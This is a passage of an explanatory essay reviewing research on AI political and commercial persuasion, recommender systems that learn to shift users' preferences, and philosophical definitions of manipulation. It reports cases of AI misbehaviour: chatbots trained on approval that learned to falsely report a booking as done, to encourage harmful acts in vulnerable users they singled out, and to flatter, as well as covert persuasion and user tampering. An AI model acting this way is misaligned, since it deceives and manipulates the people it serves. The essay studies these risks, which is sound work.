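Pennycook's "TRUE" stamps suggest a partial remedy, since they worked by making clear what a missing stamp meant. Ben could see a notice above the thread that the filter had hidden eight comments against the closure and none in favour. He would then have a reason to look for the shopkeepers' arguments, though he might equally conclude that the opponents were rude and that the filter was working as intended.

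## Messages optimised to persuade

Ben's filter strengthened one side of the argument by accident, but campaigners and advertisers try to do this deliberately. Their basic method, which is much older than AI, is to write several versions of a message, measure or predict how well each one works, keep the best, and decide who should receive it. Language models have made writing the versions almost effortless, so the hard part is finding out which one works.

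### What selection can add

Suppose the campaign for the street closure has one program that drafts 12 replies to Ben and another that predicts how far each would move his opinion. If the campaign always sends the draft with the highest prediction, its average gain over sending a random draft is roughly

gain = r × s × e

Here s is the standard deviation of the drafts' real effects, and r is the correlation, from 0 to 1, between the predicted and real effects. The top draft in a batch is typically e standard deviations above the average. If the effects follow a bell curve, e is about 1.6 for 12 drafts and 2.5 for 100.

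Suppose the drafts' persuasive effects have a standard deviation (s) of 1 point, and the correlation (r) between predicted and actual effects is 0.3. Picking the draft with the highest predicted effect then adds about half a point on average with 12 drafts, and about three-quarters of a point with 100. Writing more drafts therefore soon stops helping much. Better predictions help more, but selection adds nothing if the drafts are all equally persuasive.

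To predict which messages will persuade someone, operators need a record of what worked before. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) suggests that they could learn from clicks, users' tone, or agreement during a conversation. These signals are easy to collect, but a user who wasn't persuaded may still click on a message because it is annoying, or agree with a chatbot to end the conversation.

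Matching messages to recipients helps only if different people respond best to different messages. If the same argument works best on shopkeepers and cyclists, a campaign may as well send it to both groups. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that researchers have disputed how much people differ in this way, although most think that targeting works.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

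*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods in the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far. By Simon's count, more than 42,000 British adults took part, some more than once. They held about 91,000 conversations with 19 language models. In each conversation, the model tried to persuade the participant on one of 707 political issues. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

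The conversations moved people's agreement by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. They were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

The researchers then compared what different changes to the chatbot added:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
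| A newer GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Selecting the best of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Selecting the best of at least 12 replies (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Training the model to imitate successful conversations | 0.3, possibly chance |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

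The team trained a second model to select replies, using 56,283 conversations in which people had stated their opinions before and after. Campaigns rarely have data like that. Selection raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as an older version of GPT-4o. It helped commercial models less, perhaps because their drafts were more alike (a smaller s in the formula).

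Personalisation added surprisingly little, given how much people worry about it. But even without a profile, a chatbot can respond to what someone has just said, so the comparison shows only what the profile added to a conversation that was already somewhat personal. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages had a clear advantage over a generic one. The two teams agree that tailoring adds little, but disagree about whether conversation makes a message more persuasive.

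The number of factual claims mattered more. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between the versions tested. This is a correlation, so something else about those conversations could explain part of it.

### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the claims, using a language model whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of them accurate, but the share was lower for the most persuasive versions. When the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

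The team estimated that combining the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. Such a chatbot made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of about 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The number of false claims per conversation rose from about one to between six and seven.

David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American (*AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*) that a model asked for ever more evidence eventually runs out of true claims and starts inventing false ones. If so, the falsehoods are a by-product of the number of claims. This is supported by another result, in which a model told to use fabricated information made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive.

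The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable. Training models to imitate successful conversations made their claims about 5 percentage points more accurate without making the models less persuasive.

This limits what a fact-checking filter could achieve. At 0.3 points per claim, removing every false claim from the most persuasive conversations would reduce the chatbot's 15.9-point effect by only about 2 points. This estimate is rough because it is based on a correlation.

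### Chatbots during election campaigns

A companion study led by Hause Lin, published in *Nature* on the same day, tested chatbots during real campaigns. Two months before the 2024 US election, the team asked 2,306 Americans about their preferences, randomly assigned each to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and compared how the two groups' preferences changed. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

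The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, Waldron reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026). The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. Rand said that about one in ten participants in those countries reported changing their voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. About a third of the effect in the US experiment remained after a month, Vargiu and Nai (2025) write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

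The differences between countries probably reflect how much people already knew about the candidates. Two of the main candidates, Mark Carney in Canada and Karol Nawrocki in Poland, were far newer to politics than Trump. Scientific American reports that the largest shift came among about 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, on which few voters have long-held views.

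Lin's team also found that chatbots became much less persuasive when they couldn't use facts. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to the facts.

### What the 2026 experiments changed

Newer models are at least as persuasive, but later experiments have qualified the conclusions about what makes models persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives the details of AI's 5-point lead over champion debaters, which Tadepalli reported. The AI systems tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved people by about 13 points more than an ordinary chat. That is higher than the earlier average of 9.4, but the experiment covered only ten issues, which the debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well.

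The human opponents included four world champions and had cash bonuses and paid time for research. After losing to the AI, they practised against it and saw what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it reply as slowly and briefly as a person, with about 50 words every minute and a half instead of almost 300 at once. So the AI's main advantage in text was how much it could say and how quickly. That advantage might be smaller in speech, where nobody can take in 300 words at once.

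Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, cast doubt on the idea that more facts always make a chatbot more persuasive. They tested seven models on 19,145 people and counted how many ended up on the chatbot's side. In their second experiment, telling the model to rely on information raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17 to 20 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11, so the best method appears to depend on the model. Conversations with more sources and figures were no more persuasive, but those that suggested a concrete action were. The experiments covered only two issues, and the analysis rated how prominent the evidence was without counting claims.

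The 2025 results may also be a poor guide to what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots tried to get British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. The share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Relying on facts was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. The chatbots mostly won signatures from people who already agreed with the petition, which a survey of opinions would largely miss.

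### Advertising inside the answer

In these experiments, a chatbot tried to persuade participants about the subject they were discussing with it, whereas with insertion, the user has asked for something else, such as help choosing a book.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers choose an ebook to keep. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Those using an ordinary search page with the sponsored books near the top picked one 22.4% of the time. When a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, the figure was 26.8%, an increase that could be due to chance. When the chatbot promoted them, the figure was 61.2%.

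Only 22% of people in that last group noticed any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, that share fell to 15%. The share choosing a sponsored book also fell, to 40.7%, but was still far higher than with placement alone.

Labels barely helped. Telling people about the promotion beforehand and marking the books "Sponsored" reduced the figure from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. In politics, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* found that a short warning about an AI's motives cut persuasion by about half. A reader may reasonably think a sponsored book is still good, but a voter who learns that an argument is one-sided has a reason to discount it. The readers also had little to lose. Most of those who had chosen their book over a dollar still kept it after learning which books were sponsored.

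Chatbots can advertise in many conversations, not only in obvious cases such as helping a user choose a book. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes a test advertising system that put products or brands into 433 of 1,000 replies to real users' messages.

A political message is harder to fit into a conversation unnoticed. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed immediately. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

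### Does it work outside a paid conversation?

Sceptics such as Simon argue that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which AI doesn't remove.

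Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so for eight weeks, but only when the conversation gave it a natural opening. Others used an unmodified chatbot throughout, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

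Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a borderline statistically significant result, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on the payment, the covert version would have added about 1 percentage point to the chatbot's side, and the open conversation about 21.

This is partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people in the covert group never encountered it. The covert instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot's argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those people, assuming the instruction had no effect on anyone else. That is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

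The covert message was weak as well as rare. It was typically 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and people who were likely to hear it more often were no more persuaded. Its influence may also have faded, since the effect was larger among people whose last chance to hear the message came within a day of the survey. However, the researchers made that comparison afterwards and warn against treating it as evidence of cause and effect.

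Users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. That is a commercial risk for an operator. It may also weaken the chatbot's political influence, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is biased.

This is the best evidence on everyday use, and it supports the sceptics on the size of the effect. It doesn't rule out a larger effect from a stronger version of the chatbot, because the researchers deliberately kept this one restrained and changed only its instructions, without training it to persuade. On the other hand, they chose a subject on which opinions should move easily, and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week.

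### Would rival persuaders cancel out?

Jones and Bergen also object that if both sides use the same tools, their efforts may cancel out. Vargiu and Nai add that real voters hear many conflicting messages. An experiment with one chatbot and one argument leaves out that competition.

Rival persuaders cancel each other out only if they are roughly equal in strength, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that access to the most powerful systems may decide contests that now depend on people's skill and reasoning. Models differ in persuasiveness, as Chen's comparison of Claude and Grok shows. Even equal tools might not produce equal results. In Lin's American experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot moved its opponents more than twice as far as the pro-Trump one.

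Some effects don't cancel out. If chatbots on both sides persuade their own supporters to sign petitions, both petitions gain signatures. A rival can compete for Ben's attention on a public network, but not in a private conversation with his phone's assistant, so if the assistant recommends one book, no rival can argue there for another. The objection is strong for open campaigns with similar resources, but weak when one operator controls the conversation.

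### If the persuader also ran the filter

None of these experiments gave a persuader full control over what else people read, so any claim about the effects of combining persuasion with such control goes beyond the evidence. Suppose the company that makes Ben's phone also runs his news feed, summaries and chatbot, and wants the high street closed.

The company could create its own opportunities to raise a subject. Velez and colleagues did this on a small scale when too few people were hearing about basic income. They added an economics story to users' daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and the share who had encountered the subject rose from a third to 60% in three weeks. But the open conversation was about ten times as effective as the covert campaign, and incomplete exposure explains only a factor of two. The remaining factor of five came from what happened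 once people heard the message, so even if a filter showed everyone the same message, the open conversation would still be about five times as effective.

Removing the competition might matter more. The company could hide the shopkeepers' replies and any article correcting the chatbot's figures, so that rival persuaders no longer cancelled out the chatbot's effect and false claims were less likely to embarrass the company. It could also learn faster, because it would see what Ben read and wrote for weeks after he closed the conversation, which a campaign usually can't. That would improve its predictions and so raise r in the formula for selection.

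The same control would leave more traces. Auditors could compare Ben's feed with other people's, and hiding many posts is harder to explain away than slanting a few sentences. Ben also shops on the high street, and the company can't filter what shopkeepers tell him.

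## Why a system built to hold attention may learn to change its users

Suppose instead that the company has no opinion about the high street and only wants Ben to keep reading. Its software could still end up changing his opinions if that gets him to read more. Nobody would have to choose the new opinions, or do the measuring that Kokotajlo thought would make covert persuasion hard, because the software can learn from clicks alone.

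### How changing a user can pay

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. In a news feed, the action might be showing a post, and the reward might be 1 if the user clicks on it and 0 otherwise.

The time horizon is how far ahead the training counts rewards when it scores an action. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, uses the video game Pac-Man to explain why this matters. Eating a power pellet earns few points, but it lets the player eat the ghosts, which are worth many. Training that counted only the next few points would give a program little reason to go for the pellet.

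Designers usually set the horizon with a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks each later reward:

total = r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃ + …

If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. If it is close to 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

Now suppose the system can fill Ben's feed in one of two ways for ten rounds. Varied posts get 0.5 clicks a round, or 5.0 in total. Provocative posts about the street put him off at first and get only 0.3 clicks in each of the first two rounds. But they make him more interested in the quarrel, so they get 0.8 clicks in each of the other eight. Their total is 0.6 + 6.4, or 7.0.

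A short-sighted system, with γ at 0, picks the varied posts because 0.5 is more than 0.3. A far-sighted one, with γ at 1, picks the provocative posts if it plans over at least four rounds. The varied posts lead by 1.5 to 1.4 over three rounds, but the provocative posts lead by 2.2 to 2.0 over four. Over the full ten rounds, the provocative posts win whenever γ is above about 0.64.

The software can learn this without any concept of anger or taste, simply by detecting that users who saw provocative posts early on clicked more later. The argument assumes that the posts change Ben's taste. If they didn't, they would score 0.3 throughout, or 3.0 in total, and the software would not favour them however far ahead it planned. The same calculation applies to a music service that plays jazz to someone who comes to love it. The incentive is to change users in whatever way increases their engagement,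 which may be good or bad for them.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a system scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict, either by changing their interests or by driving away the unpredictable ones. An incentive to change users is "present" if doing so would raise the score, "revealed" if the training method can pick it up, and "pursued" if the trained system acts on it. Short-sighted training should keep the incentive from being revealed, because it never connects an action with later benefits.

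Krueger and his co-authors tested how reliably it stays hidden. In one test, a program played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round but lowered the next round's score by one point. The researchers set γ to 0, so the program should always have defected, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

Then they added a second layer of training, which ran many copies of the program side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from immediate rewards. But copies that happened to cooperate had better conditions in the next round, so they scored higher and survived. In large populations, cooperation often became dominant, even though the reward and discount factor had not changed.

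The second layer also made users' interests drift faster and further in a simulated news service. The researchers had designed the simulation so that every article at the top of the page increased users' interest in its topic. The result therefore shows only that a training method can increase drift that was already built in. They also tried rotating the copies among different groups of users, so that no copy would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

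Companies' A/B tests act as something like a second layer of selection. If companies judge versions of a feed by how many people still use the service a month later, they could end up selecting one that changes its users, even if they trained every version on immediate clicks. This is an inference from toy programs, and Krueger and colleagues didn't study any company's testing.

### User tampering

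Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, named the problem "user tampering" and defined it more exactly. Tampering is "learnable" if a recommender's choices can change users' opinions in a way that raises its later rewards. A recommender "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations never changed anyone's preferences. The definition is useful because it does not refer to the software's intentions.

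Kasirzadeh and Evans then built a simulation in which a recommender showed five simulated users 30 political articles each, one at a time, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The "strong left" user, for example, had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each article from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation.

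With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they had come to like more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It left the centrist user's preferences alone because changing them would not have produced more clicks.

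Tampering earned little more reward than a crude recommender that chose sources at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever had done best. That weakens the commercial case for tampering, but Kasirzadeh and Evans thought it made the safety problem worse, because training repeatedly settled on tampering even though a mostly harmless strategy earned about as much.

The strategy relies on opposing articles making people more partisan. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption on earlier research, including a 2018 study of social media users, but in Stray's field experiment, adding news from across the political spectrum slightly reduced polarisation. If most people react like Stray's participants, the strategy wouldn't work on them. A system might find another, but the simulation can't show that one exists. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe the simulation as "highly abstracted"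 compared with a real platform.

One possible remedy is to reward the recommender for serving users' original preferences, so that changing those preferences doesn't increase its reward. But people also change for their own reasons. If Ben became interested in local politics after joining the council, under this remedy he would keep getting a feed based on his old interests.

### Estimating and penalising changes in taste

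*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to deal with this before a company releases a new recommender. An induced preference shift is a change in what users want caused by the system serving them.

The method starts with the company's records of what each user saw and chose. A neural network learns from these records to estimate the user's current preferences and predict the next choice. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the designers have to assume a rule connecting preferences to choices, for instance that people are more likely to choose items that suit them better.

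Next, the designers run the new recommender on simulated users. The recommender offers some items, the network predicts which one the user picks, and that choice is added to the history the network uses to estimate the user's next preferences. After many rounds, the designers have a forecast of how users' preferences would drift under the new recommender, without having tried it on real people.

They then compare the forecast with a "safe shift", a change in preferences that they are willing to trust. They measure how well the items a user chooses under the new recommender would have suited the same user after the safe shift. Suppose the designers treat Ben's original taste as safe. In the last eight rounds of the earlier example, provocative posts are worth 0.8 a round by Ben's changed taste but only 0.3 by his original taste. The gap is 0.5 a round, or 4.0 in total.

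Finally, the designers build this comparison into the reward. Carroll and colleagues gave equal weight to how well the items suited users' current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have had with a random feed. If neither a random feed nor the varied posts would have changed Ben's taste, the provocative posts now score 7 + 3 + 3, or 13, and the varied posts score 5 + 5 + 5, or 15, so even a far-sighted system would pick the varied posts.

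Carroll's simulation produced a similar reversal. Higher scores mean that the items suited users better:

| Recommender | Users as they became | Users as they began | Users after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement by driving nearly everyone towards the same tastes. The short-sighted one pushed people the same way, but less strongly. The penalty prevented most of this shift but reduced engagement by 30% compared with the unpenalised far-sighted version. The paper calls that loss slight, though a company that depends on advertising might disagree.

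These figures come from training and scoring with the simulated users' true preferences, which no company has. When the researchers used only what the network had learned, it still ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overrated the harmful one, giving it a combined score of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company relying on such estimates could see which recommender was worse without realising how bad it was.

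Somebody also has to make a value judgement about which shifts count as safe. If the baseline is Ben's original preferences, everything he learns counts as damage, even what he learns from a shopkeeper's good argument. A random feed allows for change, which Carroll and colleagues call a "natural" shift, but it still depends on what people post. If most posts about the street are angry, the method would judge other feeds by comparison with a Ben whom random posts had made angry. The researchers would ideally use a user who could take in all the available content and choose freely, but nobody can collect data on such a person. They accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so their method will penalise some harmless changes. They also leave open whether the user's own view of a change should decide if it is safe, which affects how manipulation is defined.

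### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbots can learn to exploit users even without being trained to seek long-term rewards, if users reward harmful answers immediately. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on approval from simulated users in conversations of one or two exchanges. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings.

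In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error the user couldn't see. It learned to say the booking had gone through, because admitting the error earned bad ratings. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage people who wanted to take drugs or steal. When users' political questions revealed their opinions, it learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinions were.

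The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify these users from details of their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the problem, and someone who checked a few hundred ordinary conversations might have missed it too.

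Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to change the behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the models' scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying and began talking people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

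Most of these behaviours exploit what users already want or can't see, so they differ from the changes in taste that Carroll studied. The closest case involved people undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic because its users enjoyed the harmful act and then rated the chatbot more highly. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, which added little harm, but the training was too unstable for this result to be evidence against the far-sighted argument.

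### What has happened on real platforms

Meta has trained a chatbot on users' approval and tested it on the public. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart, or "Love" reaction, that people can attach to a reply from Meta AI. They trained one model to predict which replies would get a heart, then rewarded the chatbot in training based on those predictions and on scores for helpfulness and safety. They compared a mild and a strong version of this chatbot with one trained without the hearts, using at least a million messages for each.

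The strong version received 28% more hearts, an increase from about one per thousand replies to roughly 1.3. Its tone became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also began saying goodbye for no reason, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Such replies had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often leave one at the end of a conversation. The chatbot also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

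This confirms that training a real product on approval can produce behaviour nobody asked for. But the behaviour was clumsy and, if anything, worked against holding people's attention. The study measured hearts, so it can't show whether the chatbot changed anyone's opinions.

A more serious case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in A/B tests seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing it within days. The update also included several other changes, such as how the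 model used its memory of past conversations, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem was a risk of distorting beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk. A model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies didn't reliably mark such conversations down.

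Williams assumed that a few users would reward harmful replies, and these ratings make that assumption more believable. They don't show that Claude learned to seek those users out. People who rate conversations may be unusual, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may want to defer to the chatbot.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a field experiment in which a short-video platform tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos of celebrities telling people to go to bed. Among users selected for the campaign, late-night use instead rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

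Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. On their account, users' reactions to the bedtime videos revealed this existing taste, and the system kept serving them similar material. But the clicks would look much the same if the videos had created the taste. The researchers argue against simple persuasion or novelty by showing how the recommendations changed and how the effect varied with what users had seen before, but they had no direct measure of what users wanted beforehand.

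The experiment also gives some evidence of how capable such systems are. The recommender hadn't discovered the demand for celebrity videos by itself, because it predicted they would do badly and so rarely showed them. It missed this demand even though meeting it didn't require changing any users, whereas a system in the example of Ben's feed has to get through two poor rounds before the provocative posts do well.

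### Are real recommenders far-sighted enough?

That result supports a common objection to the whole argument, that many deployed recommenders plan only a short way ahead. Carroll and colleagues say that recommenders have traditionally been short-sighted. X's published formula fits this description, since it adds up the predicted reactions to a single post and includes nothing about what the user will do tomorrow. *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that YouTube switched from counting clicks to counting watch time and session length in about 2011–2012, and that platforms generally came to rely on signals such as viewing time, completed videos, shares and comments. Most of these signals are still reactions to what is on the screen. Longer-term outcomes are harder to train on, and Han and colleagues found that whether users come back is among the most difficult to model.

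The reply gives good reason to doubt that today's feeds carry out anything like Kasirzadeh and Evans's three-stage strategy, but it is less reassuring about future feeds. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender trained on the discounted rewards of a whole session. Tests on past data suggested that it would serve users better over the session than versions trained only to predict individual actions. A session is probably long enough to change what someone wants to watch that evening, though perhaps not their political views. Han and colleagues also name users' return to the service as a future training target.

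Short-sighted systems can change users too, as Carroll's simulation showed, but they don't give up clicks now to do it. If Ben picks up a taste for the quarrel from a neighbour, provocative posts will earn 0.8 immediately, and a short-sighted system will serve them as readily as a far-sighted one.

Lengthening the horizon may even be the right response to flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. People may regret impulsive decisions that a chatbot encouraged, so a later rating could catch harm that an immediate one misses. But a longer horizon also lets the system gain reward by changing the user. Whether it helps depends on whether the company can tell users it has served well from users who have become easier to please.

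In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". The newer evidence from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the video platform concerns approval and time spent, so it doesn't show how large that influence is. A platform could start to measure it by randomly assigning users to a short-sighted or a far-sighted version of the same recommender for several months, then surveying their opinions as well as counting their clicks. Outside researchers would find this difficult, because training a far-sighted recommender probably takes records from many more people than they can recruit to install a browser extension.

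## When influence counts as manipulation

Suppose a platform ran that trial and found that its far-sighted feed had shifted users' opinions. Teachers, friends and newspapers shift opinions too, so the result alone wouldn't show that the platform had manipulated anybody. That charge needs an argument, which usually goes like this:

1. The system changes what its users believe or want.
2. It does so by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning.
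3. Influence of that kind violates their cognitive autonomy, meaning their ability to form and revise beliefs by their own reasoning.
4. Therefore it wrongs them, even if the new belief is true or harmless.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the further premise that violating people's cognitive autonomy wrongs them whatever the result. Some philosophers reject that premise.

### Does the influence have to work?

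Only experiments can show whether the first premise is true, and the answer differs between systems. Slanted autocomplete shifted writers' opinions within minutes, while eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot barely shifted its users' opinions.

An operator whose system failed to influence anyone may still have done something wrong. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) compare manipulation to deception. Someone can tell a lie that nobody believes, but a lie deceives only the people who believe it. Similarly, a person has been manipulated only if the attempt affected how that person decided. Because this is hard to prove, Susser and colleagues suggest judging "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people. They apply the label to Cambridge Analytica, a political advertising firm that tried to exploit individual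 voters' weaknesses, although nobody knows how well its methods worked.

They also argue that influence can be manipulative without changing the final decision. If Ben would have supported closing the high street anyway, software that secretly steered him towards that view still interfered with how he made up his mind. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might do it better.

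### Bypassing, trickery and pressure

The second premise depends on what manipulation is. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in 2026), groups most definitions by whether they treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason can be too narrow or too broad, depending on what counts as bypassing. If only influences like hypnosis or a message flashed too fast to see count, the definition leaves out flattery, guilt trips and exaggeration, which all work through the target's own deliberation. If every influence other than rational argument counts, it includes gruesome pictures on cigarette packets and dressing smartly for an interview. One could say that some appeals to emotion are rational, but would then need a way to tell which ones,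 which the definition was supposed to provide.

Few of the systems in the experiments literally bypass reason. People using the slanted writing assistants read the suggestions, rejected many and typed most of their sentences themselves. The premise is more plausible if it relies on the word "exploiting". The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use people's ability to respond to reasons against them. Susser and his co-authors give the example of Uber's app, which might tell drivers who tried to stop work that they were $10 short of earning $330. The figure was accurate, but the target was arbitrary, and the message exploited people's well-documented dislike of stopping just short of a goal.

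The leading trickery account comes from Noggle's earlier paper, *Manipulative Actions* (1996). He imagines a manipulator adjusting three "levers" in the target's mind: belief, desire and emotion. Each has ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should fit what a person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. On Noggle's account, acting manipulatively means trying to move someone away from these ideals.

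Attention is the part that matters most for feeds. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried about losing her job. While she and her partner Jack discuss whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of the layoffs so that she will be too anxious to argue. Everything he says is true. A feed of entirely accurate posts could mislead Ben in the same way, by keeping his mind on something irrelevant to his decision.

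The ideals that matter here are the influencer's own. Noggle compares this to lying, where someone who sincerely says that the earth is flat is wrong but not lying. It follows that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating anyone, because he thinks the fear is appropriate. Noggle accepts this and adds that what the racist does may be worse than manipulation.

Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out nagging, sulking and peer pressure, which can work on people who know exactly what is going on. To cover these cases, other philosophers define manipulation as pressure too weak to count as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms with him.

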